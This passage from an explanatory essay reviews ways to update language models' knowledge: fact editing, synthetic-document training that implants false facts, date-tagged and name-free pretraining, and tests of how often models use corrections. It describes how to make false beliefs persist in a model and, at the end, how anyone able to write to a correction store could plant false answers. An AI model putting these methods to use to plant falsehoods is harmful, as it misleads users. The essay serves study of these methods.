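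Practical editing methods are more elaborate, but the problem persists. Shepard cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models often failed to apply edited facts to questions that require two or more steps of reasoning.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a recent editing method called AlphaEdit on longer stories, which were difficult to break into the single-sentence edits it required. If a sentence mentions only that "the amendment" passed by 52% to 48%, the model has no way to identify the amendment. If the sentence specifies the 2022 Kansas amendment on abortion, the key encodes the extra words as well as the subject. The edited models did poorly throughout, and making many more edits for each claim didn't consistently help.

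### Training on synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues had much more success with synthetic documents. They implanted one false fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, as follows:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true.
2. Have a language model write about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and revise each one.
3. Add 40,000 ordinary web documents.
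4. Train the model on the mixture with the usual next-token objective.

The synthetic documents totaled about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per fact to generate. Models usually learned a plausible fact from 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

Paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the fact, but much less well on questions about its consequences. This fits the explanation for why edits fail, since varied documents connect a fact with many other subjects and a single edit doesn't.

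The 24 false facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others concerned earlier events, technical details, or basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Three kinds of test measured how deeply each fact was embedded in the model.

Models trained on documents that stated a false fact used it in other tasks, and so did models given the fact in a persuasive system prompt. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F was asked to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Only absurd facts often failed to carry over to practical tasks such as writing code.

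The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the false fact for four turns. Models prompted with the fact often abandoned it, while models trained on documents stating it mostly kept it unless it was absurd. More reasoning hardly helped. With up to 1,200 tokens to think, Qwen3-32B changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

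**Internal representation.** A probe is a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal state. In the strictest test, run on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes on all topics but one and tested them on the one left out. The probes classified most implanted facts as false, but missed all those about later events and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events.

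A model's beliefs could still be inconsistent. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but called it an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

For later events, Slocum and colleagues' results don't show that training can make a model accept a startling true event. They chose real events that had surprised people, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and implanted versions in which the events hadn't happened. Many of these versions were already plausible to the original model. A fact's probability before training also predicted fairly well how firmly training implanted it (r² was near 0.6 on most measures), so a true report as unlikely as Maduro's capture would probably need more documents than a routine one.

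### Side effects of synthetic documents

A model trained on many documents about one subject may bring up that subject when it isn't relevant. One model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when someone asked what to consider before a career in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web text to the training data reduced this. So did starting each synthetic document with a tag that the model wasn't trained to predict. The model then learned to link the material with the tag. Even with both measures, it mentioned the subject somewhat more often than it had before the training.

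The training also did little to filter out falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This weakened belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. The original model could easily identify such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but it learned from them anyway. Making the people and institutions in the documents seem more or less credible also made no strong difference.

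A developer who uses this method for news therefore has to check every claim before training. If an early report turns out to be wrong, the developer has to train the model further to remove it, whereas they could just delete a mistaken note from a system prompt.

### Pretraining with dates attached

Other remedies change what a model learns. In 2022, Dhingra and colleagues proposed training a model on text together with its date. This should help in the earlier iPhone example. If all the sentences about the older phone were written before the new one's launch and the rest were written after it, a model trained this way could use the date to predict the right phone with near certainty, instead of splitting its probability between the two. A user could then get the newer answer by giving the model today's date.

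Hossain and colleagues' date prefixes worked similarly on models with ordinary pretraining, but only when the weights already contained the newer name. Dates in the training text can't teach a model about events after the data ends. They may not prevent the errors about fiction either. A model trained on dated text could learn that a forecast about 2025 was written in 2024, but it wouldn't have seen a real news report dated 2025.

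### Pretraining without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took the opposite approach and tried to stop the model from learning such facts. Before pretraining, software replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders, such as PERSON184. A name kept the same placeholder throughout a document but not from one document to the next, so the model could follow a document without learning anything lasting about the people in it. The software left numbers and dates unchanged. When someone uses the model, the same software replaces the names in the question and any accompanying documents, then restores them in the answer.

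The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in this replacement. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion weights and trained on 2.5 billion tokens. One with 1.7 billion weights also trained on 10 and 20 billion tokens, and the table gives its results after 10 billion. Both versions answered from Wikipedia passages returned by a keyword search, which didn't always find the right one.

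| Test | Ordinary model | Without names | Relative gain | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 35.7 | 44.9 | 26% | 11% → 19% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 52.8 | 63.4 | 20% | 10% → 17% |
| FEVER (claims to check) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 6% | 13% → 20% |

Cohen and colleagues describe the gains as 20–25%, which fits the two sets of questions but not FEVER. The score rose more when the search missed the right passage (from 54.3 to 62.7) than when it found the passage (from 86.1 to 89.4).

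In exchange, the model loses almost all its factual knowledge. Without a document, its answers to factual questions were close to random at every model size. The software that replaces names also missed an estimated 10–13% of them, and it could give "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, so the model might not link them to the same person.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained them further on each test before measuring them. It isn't clear that the gains would hold in a large model, which would also have much more knowledge to lose. That knowledge helps protect a model against false claims. In FutureBench, GPT-5.1 adopted far fewer false answers about events it could have learned about than about later ones. A model without names would have to judge every report as if it were about strangers, so I expect it would accept a false report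 about a famous person more readily.

### Accepting corrections and accepting errors

Shepard's tests of corrections give the most direct evidence of this trade-off. An assistant may save its processed version of a long document and reuse it for many questions. When a fact changes, the fix that takes the least computation is to leave the saved version unchanged and add a correction beside it.

Shepard gave Llama 3.1 8B invented texts of about 6,000 tokens in which one fact was out of date, along with a sentence correcting it. Answering each question required two facts. For example, a text might say who leads a project and which city it is based in, and the question would ask where that person's project is based. Shepard kept only the questions that the model got right from a corrected text and wrong from the old one, so every failure came from not using the correction.

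Given a single correction, the model used it on about 34% of these questions and mostly repeated the old fact on the rest. When 511 other updates accompanied the correction, the rate fell to 9%. Adding the same amount of text without any revisions lowered the rate much less, so competing revisions caused most of the drop. Selecting only the most relevant updates raised the rate to 23.5%, still well below the rate with a single correction.

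The wording had a far larger effect:

| Form of a single update | How often the model used it |
|---|---|
| Labelled value, without the question | 10.6% |
| Ordinary sentence revising the fact | about 34% |
| Bare revised fact | 44.4% |
| Labelled value, with the question | 92.4% |
| Prose that includes the question | 92.9% |
| Labelled false value, with the question | 87.7% |

Including the question saves the model from having to work out what the update is about, but it did not help the model tell true updates from false ones. Adding it raised the use of both true and false values by about 82 percentage points.

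If 90 of every 100 updates were true, at these rates the model would adopt about 83 of the true ones and 9 of the 10 false ones. About 90% of the updates it adopted would be true, the same share as among the updates it received.

Whether the added question is worth using therefore depends on who writes the updates. If adopting a false update does r times as much harm as missing a true one, the question does more good than harm only when there are more than r true updates for each false one. A hospital's own records might easily meet that condition, but text from the open web might not.

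The result comes mainly from one small model, although a brief check on Qwen3-8B showed the same benefit from including the question. In the test with false values, the saved text was also out of date, so the model exchanged one wrong answer for another, and the experiment doesn't show how often it would have abandoned a correct answer.

Shepard suggests having a model generate the questions that each new update might answer and storing those questions with the update. This would make corrections much more effective, but a wrongly matched question could spread an error just as effectively. It would also make attacks easy, since anyone who could add text to the store could put a false answer under a question that users were likely to ask.
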